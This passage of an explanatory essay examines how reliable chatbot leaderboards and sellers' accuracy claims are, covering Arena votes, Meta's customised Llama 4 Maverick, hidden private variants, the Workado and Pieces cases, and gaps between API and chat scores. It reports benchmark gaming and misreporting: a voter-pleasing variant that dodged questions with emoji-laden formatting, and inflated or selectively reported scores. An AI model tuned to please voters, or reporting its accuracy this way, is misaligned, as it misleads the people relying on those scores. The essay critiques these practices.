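The evidence on citations is more worrying, because a citation looks like proof. Miroyan and colleagues found that voters preferred answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, they had a language model check whether each cited web page supported the claim next to it. In their analysis of the votes, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). It seems that most voters either didn't open the links or didn't mind if they were irrelevant.

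### Do voters pick the right answer?

Someone has to mark the answers independently to learn how often the preferred answer is also correct. The studies that come closest to doing this are small.

Miroyan and colleagues had three experts compare 100 pairs of answers from Search Arena. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the voters 68% of the time. Random voting would have produced 50% agreement, so the votes weren't random. But this agreement doesn't establish that the winning answers were true, because the experts were also stating which answer they preferred.

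*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares people's preferences with a correctness score assigned by a language model, though not on Arena. Eight people judged pairs of answers with the source text in front of them. When they preferred one answer, their choice matched the score in 41 of 57 cases (72%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 82%. Arena voters see no source text, so they would probably do worse on questions of fact.

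Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data to AI developers, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer had invented a quote from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that paid judges are better than volunteers, and the 52% depends on its own judgement of which answers were better. If the figure were accurate, Arena's voters would have done no better than chance. That is hard to reconcile with the experts' 68%, and with the tendency of models that do well in public votes to do well on other tests.

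None of these studies compares a large sample of Arena votes with independently established answers. Such a study would have to use questions with correct answers, and many Arena requests have no correct answer.

### Taking style out of the ranking

Arena addresses the problem of presentation with a method called style control, which adds the differences in length and formatting between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry model. A chatbot then gets credit only for the wins that these differences don't predict.

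Compar:IA turns on its own version of style control by default. On July 27, 2026, this setting raised OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and lowered the French company Mistral's Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. Both rankings used the same votes, so reports that day placing the Mistral model 2nd and 28th could both have been right.

Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that adjusting the ranking for formatting makes it a better measure of ability. They compared the raw and adjusted rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, for the 38 models that appeared in both the rankings and the index. The correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking and 0.70 for the adjusted one. The adjusted ranking agreed slightly less well than the raw one with each of the seven capability measures they used, although chance could explain every difference. If better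 models also tend to format their answers better, adjusting for formatting removes some real evidence of quality. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

Style control can adjust for features that a program can count, such as bold text. It doesn't adjust for false statements, because someone would first have to work out which sentences in millions of answers are false.

### The Llama 4 Maverick that nobody could download

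In early April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. In its announcement, quoted by Willison, Meta said that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. This version differed from the released one. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version ranked second, or fifth with style control. When LMArena tested the released version a few days later, it ranked 32nd.

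Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests so that people could see what had happened. The model's answers were longer and more heavily formatted than other models' answers, and often included emoticons. According to Surge AI, when someone asked the model the time, it avoided the question and replied with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis.

In a statement that Willison reproduced, Arena wrote that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers". It said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to "optimize for human preference", and it promised to tighten its policies. Meta acknowledged using the experimental version. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on test questions. He blamed mixed reports about their quality on services that had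 not yet set them up properly. Setup problems might explain some of the poor results elsewhere, but not why Meta advertised the score of a model that people couldn't download.

Anyone who downloaded Maverick because it ranked second was relying on the third premise, which falsely assumed that the system that earned the record is the one that will answer. The fall to 32nd probably exaggerates the difference in quality, since The Decoder notes that the gaps between neighbouring models were often marginal. But style control had moved the experimental version down only three places, so either the two versions differed in substance or the experimental one pleased voters in ways that style control doesn't measure, such as its tone.

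### Picking the best of many variants

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues published a much broader criticism of Arena, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They combined several sources of data, covering 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies tested many private variants of a model on Arena under anonymous names, then published only the one they chose. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 such variants from Meta, ahead of the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. These counts are approximate because they identified the owners mainly by asking the anonymous models who had made them.

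Choosing the best of several scores raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. A measured rating differs from the true rating by chance because it comes from a limited number of votes. Suppose ten equal variants each get 1,200 votes against equal opponents, which gives each rating a standard error of roughly 10 points. The chance that any one variant is rated less than 15 points above its true rating is about 93.3%. The chance that this is true of all ten is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. So about half the time, the highest-rated variant will be at least 15 points above its true rating.

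The average gain from luck is also about 15 points, or 1.54 standard errors. It would be about 6 points with two variants and 20 with 27. A model with a 15-point lead would get only 52% of the votes against its rival, but the lead can move it up several places where models have similar scores. To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

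The bonus from luck shrinks as votes accumulate. If the winning variant collects as many votes after its release as it had before, and Arena combines them, the average bonus halves. But real variants are not identical, and a company that tries 27 of them may find one that voters really do like more, an advantage that won't fade with further votes. Whether such a model is also right more often depends on what the voters were able to check.

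### Who gets the data

Companies can also use Arena to learn what its visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. Large companies had more models on the site, and those models took part in more contests. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests.

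The data can be useful because the questions repeat. About 7.3% of the questions in the December 2024 sample appeared again word for word in January. To see how much a developer might gain, Singh and colleagues trained the same small model on three mixtures of data and compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. The test questions came from ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

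| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

After training on Arena data, the model's win rate more than doubled, but its MMLU score fell slightly. The training made the model better at giving the kind of answer that wins on Arena, but not at answering exam questions.

Most of the lead researchers work for Cohere, whose models appear in the ranking. They disclose this and say they began the study because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests. Their stake in the ranking is a good reason to consider the other side's account as well.

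### Arena's reply

Arena published a point-by-point response. It agreed to state more clearly that all providers may test several variants, to mark which models it had retired, and to label some scores as provisional. It disputed most of the rest:

- **Luck from private testing.** The study had put the gain from testing variants at 100 points or more. Arena objected that this came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. By its own analysis, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would shrink to zero as new votes arrived.
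- **Real improvement.** Any larger gain had to come from a better model, and helping companies find their best model was a good thing.
- **Identical copies.** The two copies' scores were within each other's margins of error, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise.
- **Favouritism.** Any provider could submit as many variants as Arena had room for. Larger companies submitted more because they made more. Arena had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, which it said was two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.
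- **Secrecy.** Its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and it had always published results only for models available to the public.
- **Open models.** They accounted for 40.9% of the contests, not the 8.8% that the study gave, because the study had left out models such as Llama.
- **Training on Arena data.** The experiment used a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, with no human votes, so it didn't show what would happen on Arena itself.
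- **Unequal exposure.** Arena showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, whoever had made them.

Arena is probably right about how many points luck can add. The calculation above gives about 14 points for 50 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each, which is close to Arena's figure of 11. The study's simulation results are also inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. The dispute over open models has largely disappeared, because the study now gives separate figures for open-weight and fully open-source models, which add up to 38.6%.

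The reply about training data is correct but less decisive. Singh and colleagues report that ArenaHard results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's human rankings, so a large gain on ArenaHard is at least a reason to expect some gain on Arena.

The two sides disagree most about whether a model that pleases voters more is a better model. In another statement, reported by The Decoder, Arena said that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". That is hard to dispute when the task is writing a letter to a landlord, but for a question about a blood thinner it is true only if the voters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Willison complained that Arena's first response didn't address companies picking their best score. He wanted a note beside each top model with the number of variants its maker had tried and the scores of the others.

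### How few votes can change first place

Huang and colleagues found that removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to change which model came first. In both votes, the second-placed model, an early version of GPT-4, had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Without those losses, it overtook another version of GPT-4 for first place.

This is a worst case, because the researchers searched for the most influential votes. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the top model. The result shows that the top two models were practically tied. Basketball rankings can be nearly as fragile, since removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team. But on MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, changing first place required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. The experts may have helped, but MT-bench also had only six models, which leaves more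 room for clear gaps between them.

People can also deliberately distort the rankings. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred fake votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the ranking. In another study they cite, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved models by up to five places. Arena tries to prevent manipulation by blocking bots, limiting the number of votes from each internet address, and looking for suspicious patterns.

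### The rules now

The current policy, which Arena (2026) last updated on April 30, deals more directly with what went wrong with Maverick. A company that wants a score for an unreleased model must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must also publicly promise to release the model within two weeks of the score. If the released model differs, Arena will remove it from the leaderboard until Arena can retest it. The previous policy, which LMArena (2025) published in September, had no such rules.

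Arena needs at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. If it collected those votes before the model's release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in, which limits the effect of luck. Arena no longer automatically shows higher-scoring models more often, although new and leading models can still get extra exposure.

Companies can still test several variants in private, receive the results, and withdraw any variants they don't want. Arena also still shares conversations with them to help improve their unreleased models. The policy doesn't require anyone to publish the number of variants or their scores, so the second premise, that the whole record is reported, remains weak. The third premise is now stronger, at least on whether the model Arena tests is the same one the company releases.

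### What second place is worth

When a model ranks high on Arena, people who asked their own questions and didn't know which model they were judging tended to prefer its answers. For the daughter, that is better evidence than an advertisement or a famous name. The correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch index, although it comes from the French site rather than Arena, suggests that a model near the top of such a ranking is usually more capable than one near the bottom.

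A ranking made from public votes is much weaker evidence when models are close together, or for people who differ from the voters. Singh and colleagues note that Arena's visitors lean towards software developers. In a released sample of about 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions concerned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy became suspicious of the ranking when a Gemini model far ahead in first place seemed worse to him in daily use than Claude 3.5, which ranked much lower. He suggested looking instead at OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, because its rankings reflect which models they choose for real work. Willison liked the idea, but noted that a single large customer could distort those figures.

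If the daughter wants help with a letter, second place is a good reason to try her chatbot, and she can judge the result herself. For the painkiller question, she would gain little by switching to the first-place model. If it led by 10 points, voters would prefer its answers about 51 times in 100, and both answers might be wrong.

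## Accuracy claims made by sellers

A company that tests its own product also decides which results the public sees. Arena lets developers try several private variants of a model and list only one, but people outside the company cast the votes. A seller preparing an advertisement may choose the test, the settings and the wording, and whether to publish anything. Buyers therefore can't easily rely on the second premise of the argument from a record, that the record shown is complete.

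A seller's accuracy figure may be false, but even a true one can mislead if the test suited the product better than customers' work does, or if the seller doesn't say what the figure counts. The buyer sees only a percentage in each case, and someone usually has to find the original test to tell these cases apart.

### A 98% score from research abstracts

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that judged whether a person or an AI system had written a text. An unlimited subscription cost $49 a month. The company's website advertised the tool as 98% accurate, or 98.3% in some places.

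The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against deceptive advertising, traced Workado's 98.3% figure to its source. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway built the model behind Workado's tool for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and then tested it on academic text, other text and a mixture of the two. Workado took the 98.3% from the academic results and advertised it to marketers, students and other writers.

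The students had also published lower scores for non-academic text. Their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written text. Workado didn't run its own test on the kind of text its customers submitted. It also advertised the tool for detecting text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, although the students had trained the model only on text from ChatGPT.

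The 98.3% figure may have accurately described the tool's results on the academic test. It misled customers because their texts were of a different kind and because Workado left out results that were more relevant to their needs. If the FTC is right, Workado also falsely claimed that the tool had been trained on blog posts and Wikipedia.

The FTC also confused two of the figures. Its press release gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general text, and an official said it "did no better than a coin toss". But in the complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model correctly identified, which does not measure how it classified human writing. If half the texts in the non-academic test were human and the 53.2% and 74.5% figures both come from that test, the model must have recognised about 95.8% of the human texts, since the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5. It would then have wrongly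 flagged about 4% of human texts, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

On the same assumptions, the tool would be correct about 93% of the time when it called a text AI-written, but only about 67% of the time when it called one human. An editor who accepted every text it called human would let through about one AI-written text for every two human ones.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must keep its test data and any documents on why those data suit the expected use. Documenting this honestly would have shown the company that research abstracts were a poor test for marketing copy. It must also keep records of any steps it took to avoid overlap between the training and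 test data.

Customers don't have the same access to the evidence. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a duty to post a statement about the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such duty, though it still refers to a provision on public statements. Two advocacy groups also asked the FTC to require independent testing. The FTC declined, replying that the order already required sufficient evidence, which could include independent tests.

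### Fewer than one severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) announced a settlement over the company's claim of a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals had been sending patient data to Pieces in real time.

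In a press release marking its first million summaries, Pieces Technologies (2023) gave a hallucination rate of "<.001" in the opening points and a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1% in the text. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* lists separate rates for "critical" and "severe" hallucinations from the advertising that Texas investigated. The last column below is based on the assumption that each rate is the proportion of summaries that are faulty.

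| Source | Published claim | Most errors in a million summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 release, opening points | Hallucination rate "<.001" | Under 1,000 |
| 2023 release, text | Severe rate below 0.1% | Under 1,000 |
| Disputed advertising | Critical rate below 0.001% | Under 10 |
| Disputed advertising | Severe rate below 1 per 100,000 | Under 10 |

The two rates in the disputed advertising look different but are equal, and both are one-hundredth of the rate in the 2023 release. The software may have improved, since the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the error rate was falling rapidly. But ".001" and "0.001%" are also easy to confuse, and a hospital manager who missed the percent sign would misjudge the rate by a factor of a hundred.

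The meaning of a rate below 1 per 100,000 also depends on what is being counted. If the rate is per statement and each summary contains 20 statements, up to one summary in 5,000 could have a severe error. A summary could also get a patient's medication wrong without counting as a severe hallucination if the company put that mistake in a milder category. Pieces credited its low rate partly to human supervision, so the figure may describe the software and its human checkers together.

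Even with clear definitions, supporting such a low rate takes a great deal of checking. If a company checks *n* randomly chosen summaries and finds no severe errors, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. It would need to find no severe errors in about 3,000 summaries to support a rate below 1 in 1,000, and in about 300,000 to support a rate below 1 in 100,000. At five minutes each, checking 300,000 summaries would take a clinician 25,000 hours. A program could check them faster, but the company would then need to know how many severe errors the program missed.

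The attorney general's office concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate", but its announcement gave no corrected rate. Pieces denied any wrongdoing. In a statement to The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*), it said its rate came from an independently developed classification of errors by severity, and that no industry-wide classification existed. If that is true, it is a reason to publish the classification with the rate, since hospitals had no common standard to use instead.

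The public evidence therefore doesn't show whether the figure was false, or was true under a definition that readers didn't have. The settlement mostly addresses the missing definition. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) explains that Pieces must either disclose what any metric in its advertising means and how it calculated the metric, or hire an independent auditor. Pieces must also tell customers about known limitations and possible harmful uses. The agreement lasts five years and involved no payment.

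### Legal research without hallucinations

Some sellers have claimed that their AI tools do not hallucinate at all. In 2023, several companies sold lawyers research tools that used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. Casetext said this method was "eliminating" hallucinations, Thomson Reuters said it avoided them, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations.

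Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested sellers' accuracy claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, the first preregistered evaluation of AI legal research tools. Preregistered means that they recorded their plan before collecting the results. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. If a lawyer asked ten questions and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one hallucination would be about 84% at the lower rate and 98% at the higher one.

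A claim of zero hallucinations is much easier to test than Pieces's claim of 1 in 100,000, because one counterexample refutes it. But the tester must first know what the claim covers. LexisNexis replied that its promise covered the linked citations, not everything in the answer, which fits the wording that Magesh and Surani quote. A tool can link to a real case and still misstate what the court decided. A lawyer who read "hallucination-free" as a promise about the answer would have misunderstood, but understandably.

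Thomson Reuters replied that the product had been more accurate in the company's own tests, which were based on how customers used it. That may also be true, since customers may ask easier questions than researchers do. But outsiders can't check a private test, and Magesh and Surani note that the companies' claims are hard to assess because these products are closed.

The tools did hallucinate less than GPT-4, the general-purpose model used for comparison, and the companies could have truthfully advertised that improvement. Their tools have presumably changed since 2024, so neither the 17% and 33% figures nor the old advertisements are a reliable guide to today's versions.

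### How a company fills a launch table

When a company launches a new model, it usually publishes a table of benchmark scores alongside those of older models or competitors. The table can mislead even if every number in it is correct.

Suppose two models are equally good, and chance alone decides which scores higher on each of twenty benchmarks. Each model will lead on about ten, and the chance that it leads on at least five is over 99%. Either maker can therefore almost always publish a table of five benchmarks on which its own model leads.

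A reader who sees five wins can't tell how many benchmarks the company tried. Real models do differ, and the company may have good reasons for choosing those benchmarks, such as showing what it built the model to do. Arena's hidden variants raise a similar problem, except that the company chooses between models rather than tests.

More than one company can also claim to lead the same benchmark. Based on Artificial Analysis's October 2026 results, Anthropic could truthfully advertise the highest accuracy, and Google could truthfully advertise the best net score or the lowest hallucination rate. An advertisement that gave only the hallucination rate would omit that the model answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

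Companies can also choose the settings for a test. Extra computing, added tools or repeated attempts can raise a model's score on the same benchmark, so a user who sees only the score from the best setting may expect better performance than she will get.

A comparison with a rival also depends on the rival's settings. For example, letting Gemini 3 Pro reason before answering raised its recall of facts from little-read Wikipedia pages by about 20 points. If a company let its own model reason first but not an identical rival, it would report a lead of about 20 points. Disclosing the settings in a footnote would be more honest, but a non-expert may not realize that they account for the whole lead.

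Companies also have reasons not to publish false scores. Other developers can often test a model within days of its release, as happened with Llama 4 Maverick, and a false score would embarrass the company. Some companies even publish unflattering results. OpenAI did so with gpt-5-thinking-mini's accuracy on SimpleQA, although that result also supported its argument against judging models by accuracy alone. Selective reporting is a safer way to make a model look good than lying, because outsiders who repeat the published tests will get the same scores.

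### What the law requires

In the United States, an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The FTC accused Workado of making a claim that was false or misleading, "or was not substantiated at the time". A company can therefore break the law even if its figure later turns out to be right. State laws can also apply, as the Pieces case shows.

It is less clear how much evidence an AI company needs. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for AI performance claims were still developing and would probably require information about a model's training and testing. Enforcement is also slow. The order against Workado became final fourteen months after its disputed advertisements stopped running in June 2024. Each further violation could cost the company up to $53,088.

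Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk, which include some used in hiring, education and medical devices, to be suitably accurate. Providers must declare the levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, even if their advertising doesn't mention accuracy.

The duty was postponed in 2026 and does not apply yet. It starts on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Even then, the instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, so a job applicant may never see the accuracy figure for the software that assessed her.

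Neither law requires the maker of a general chatbot to publish a success rate for questions about blood thinners. American advertising law requires companies to have evidence for the claims they make, so a company that makes no claim about drug interactions needs no evidence about them. Article 15 covers only high-risk systems, and a general chatbot doesn't become one just because someone asks it about medication. A company that advertises fewer hallucinations needs evidence for that claim, but a test on short factual questions might be enough.

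The daughter could reasonably treat the missing figure as a bad sign if she knew the company had run the test, since a company with a good result would probably publish it. But the company may never have measured how often its chatbot is right about drug interactions, or it may have a good result and not want to encourage people to use the chatbot in place of a pharmacist.

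## The tested model and the chatbot people use

Suppose a company did test its model on drug interactions and published a good score. The testers would probably have sent their questions through the API, while the daughter types hers into the chat interface. The score applies to her answer only if it comes from the system that was tested, which is the third premise of the argument from a record. That premise failed for Llama 4 Maverick. It can also fail when a company releases the same model it tested, because a chatbot has other components besides the model.

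The tested model and the chatbot people use can differ in at least seven ways. The last column of this table shows how Wang and colleagues handled each one when they compared API and chat answers.

| | In a chat interface | In the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | The provider adds its own text to the user's message | Left in place, and imitated in a separate API test |
| Routing | The provider's software may choose the model | Model picked from the menu; hidden routing still possible |
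| Reasoning effort | The user or provider sets how much the model reasons before replying | Varied in a separate API test |
| Subscription tier | Free users may get a smaller model | One paid tier per provider |
| Web search | The model may look things up first | Off, or for Gemini discouraged by an instruction |
| Memory | Details from earlier chats can shape the answer | Off |
| Fallback | Another model answers after a usage limit or a safety check | Request rate capped; hidden switches still possible |

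The subscription tier can also limit how much text the model can read. 9to5Google lists a limit of 32,000 tokens, or about 50 pages of text, for free users of Google's Gemini app. A score from a test on longer documents wouldn't apply to those users.

### The same prompts, sent two ways

Between March 6 and May 24, 2026, Wang and colleagues at Stanford University sent identical prompts to two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini, through both the ordinary chat websites and the APIs. The prompts came from nine benchmarks, including shortened versions of MMLU and AA-Omniscience, a test of social bias, and a test of sycophancy, the tendency to side with whoever is asking. A program submitted each question to the website and the API within seconds of each other, so an update was unlikely to explain a difference. The researchers ran every question five times each way.

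The seven systems scored on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chat interface, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 5.6. On these tests, that is roughly the difference between getting 13% and 16% of answers wrong. All seven did worse in the chat interface, by between 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) and 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking).

Gaps on single benchmarks could be much larger. Each WinoGrande question gives two options for filling a blank in a sentence, so a blind guess is right half the time. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% on it through the API and 75% in ChatGPT, so it made about four times as many mistakes in ChatGPT. The difference was statistically significant in 42 of the 63 pairings of a system with a benchmark, and the chat interface did better in two of those.

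The sycophancy test accounts for a good part of the average gap. It presents a personal dispute in two versions, one where the person asking is right and one where they are wrong, and marks a model down for siding with them both times. The test doesn't measure accuracy in the ordinary sense. On the other eight benchmarks, the average gap was about 2.3 points.

The order of the seven systems only partly carried over from the API to the chat interface. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation was 0.11 on MMLU, where API scores ranged only from about 92% to 96%, and 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where they ranged from about 12% to 63%. Seven systems are too few to measure a correlation precisely, and scores as close as those on MMLU might change order even if the researchers repeated the API test. But a buyer can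 trust a wide lead more than a narrow one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by five points on WinoGrande through the API but scored slightly lower than it in the chat interface.

Wang and colleagues write that moving from the API to the chat interface can hurt performance as much as going back a full model version. The sizes are reasonable to compare, but the wording suggests that the newer version was better. In their API tests, GPT 5.4 with reasoning turned off scored 1.3 points lower on average than GPT 5.3. They use a 4.5-point difference between the versions, which is calculated without regard to which version did better on each benchmark.

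### What might cause the gap

One possible cause of the gap between API and chatbot scores is the chatbot's hidden instructions. The researchers added publicly circulated versions of these instructions to the API prompts. They calculated that this reduced the average size of the gap only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Averaging the results in their table gives about 3.8 points before and 4.2 after, so the instructions did not substantially reduce the gap by either calculation. The circulated text may be incomplete or out of date. In one case, adding it cut GPT 5.3 Instant's score on a sentence-completion test from 88% to 63%, while the actual chatbot scored 91%.

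The added instructions did make the API's answers less consistent, and so more like the chatbot's. Changing the settings that control randomness had no significant effect on accuracy. Changing the reasoning effort had little effect, but the researchers tried this on only two benchmarks. WinoGrande wasn't one of them, so a difference in effort could still explain some of GPT 5.4's 19-point drop.

The models themselves may also have differed. Providers don't generally reveal the exact version that answers in a chat, so Wang and colleagues had to match the names in the chat menu to the closest names on the API. They tested one paid tier per provider, which leaves out free users, and used standard test questions, which are tidier than most conversations.

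A user can't get a figure for her own chatbot just by subtracting 3.4 points from its published score. The researchers turned off web search and memory where they could, but an ordinary user may have both on. The results for Google's AI Overviews suggest that search could easily matter more than everything the researchers measured.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A test can also make a model look worse than the product built on it. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules by playing, and it scores higher if it uses fewer moves. A harness is the software that shows the model each game and passes back its moves. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two top scores on the same day, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

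With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning from earlier moves and condenses long conversations so it can reuse its earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
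| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

All twelve scores belong to Astra, so "Astra's score" means little unless the harness and the effort come with it.

OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. The score rose to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI benefits from the higher figure, but its customers do get those settings. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness so that people can compare companies' models under the same conditions. It now publishes both kinds of score with labels.

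Comparing scores from different harnesses misleads readers. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the press widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

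Keeping earlier reasoning helps in a long game, but the first message in a new chat has none to keep. The 37-point difference therefore doesn't mean the daughter should expect a similar one.

### Which model answers

Someone who reads about GPT-6 Astra and then opens ChatGPT may well get a different model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that "GPT-6" in the chat menu means GPT-6 Sol at every setting from Instant to Extra High, and GPT-6 Astra only at the Pro setting. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* confirms that the menu shows Sol as GPT-6. The Pro setting isn't available in ordinary chats on the Plus plan. People on the Free plan and the cheaper Go plan get GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and lowest-cost model of the previous family, even when they select "Think" for a harder question.

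The amount of reasoning can also change while the menu selection stays the same. On the Business plan, ChatGPT can add reasoning automatically when "Instant" is selected, though users can adjust this in the settings. An earlier version of the general help page said that Instant doesn't do this on the Plus and Pro plans, but that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety". OpenAI later removed that passage, and it is unclear whether the behaviour also changed.

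Usage limits can also cause a switch. When someone on the $200 Pro plan uses up the week's GPT-6 Pro messages, OpenAI automatically moves them to GPT-5.6 Thinking at its medium setting. Someone who reaches a limit on the other reasoning settings "may continue with another available model". The help page says ChatGPT shows when an allowance resets, if it has that information, but doesn't mention a label on the answer itself.

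OpenAI's rules for switching ChatGPT users to a weaker model change often. In spring 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT's hidden backup model just got smarter* described a fallback model that users couldn't select from the menu. By June, OpenAI was moving Plus and Go users to a "mini" model after 160 messages in three hours. Free and Go users now have unlimited everyday text chats, so old warnings about being switched mid-conversation may no longer apply to them.

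Anthropic's chatbot switches models mainly for safety. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that automated checks stop Fable 5 and 5.1 from answering some requests, and Opus 5 answers instead. The checks affect a large fraction of "dual-use" biology questions, which could help either research or an attack, in fields such as toxicology and drug design. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as less capable in biology and chose it partly for that reason, since it would be less help to someone planning harm.

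The daughter's question is probably too ordinary to trigger a switch to Opus. But Anthropic admits that its checks sometimes flag harmless requests, and the checks also cover memory, attached files and search results, so something she never typed could cause a switch. If that happened, she would see a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and Opus would stay selected in the menu for the rest of the conversation. Fable 5.1's 68% accuracy on AA-Omniscience would then describe a different model from the one that wrote her answer.

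She could turn automatic switching off, but then the conversation would pause. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar notices for Opus 5 and 5.5, and adds that developers using the API must set up switching themselves. Without switching, a tester would get no answer to a flagged question, while a chat user with the usual settings would get one from another model.

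Anthropic hasn't always made its safeguards this visible. In June 2026, the company apologised for how it had handled some of Fable 5's safeguards around the development of advanced language models, and said users would now see when a flagged request went to Opus 4.8 (WinBuzzer, 2026).

### When is it still the same source?

A pharmacist who is tired, or has a reference book open, is still the same person, and her record is still evidence about her. A chatbot's closest equivalent to the person might be the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. By that standard, Astra is the same source in both harnesses, but its scores there ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%, so the same weights don't guarantee a similar success rate.

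Models with different weights can get nearly the same score. Through the API, GPT 5.3 scored 50.4% on AA-Omniscience and GPT 5.4, with reasoning off, scored 49.9%. The product name doesn't always identify the model either, since "GPT-6" can refer to two different models.

For someone deciding whether to trust an answer, two set-ups count as the same source if they have the same success rate on her kind of question. They can therefore be the same source for one purpose and different sources for another. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.6% on science exam questions both through the API and in the chat interface. On the sycophancy test, it scored 79% through the API and 68% in the chat interface. Its API record was a good guide to the chatbot's science answers but overstated the quality of its advice on personal disputes.

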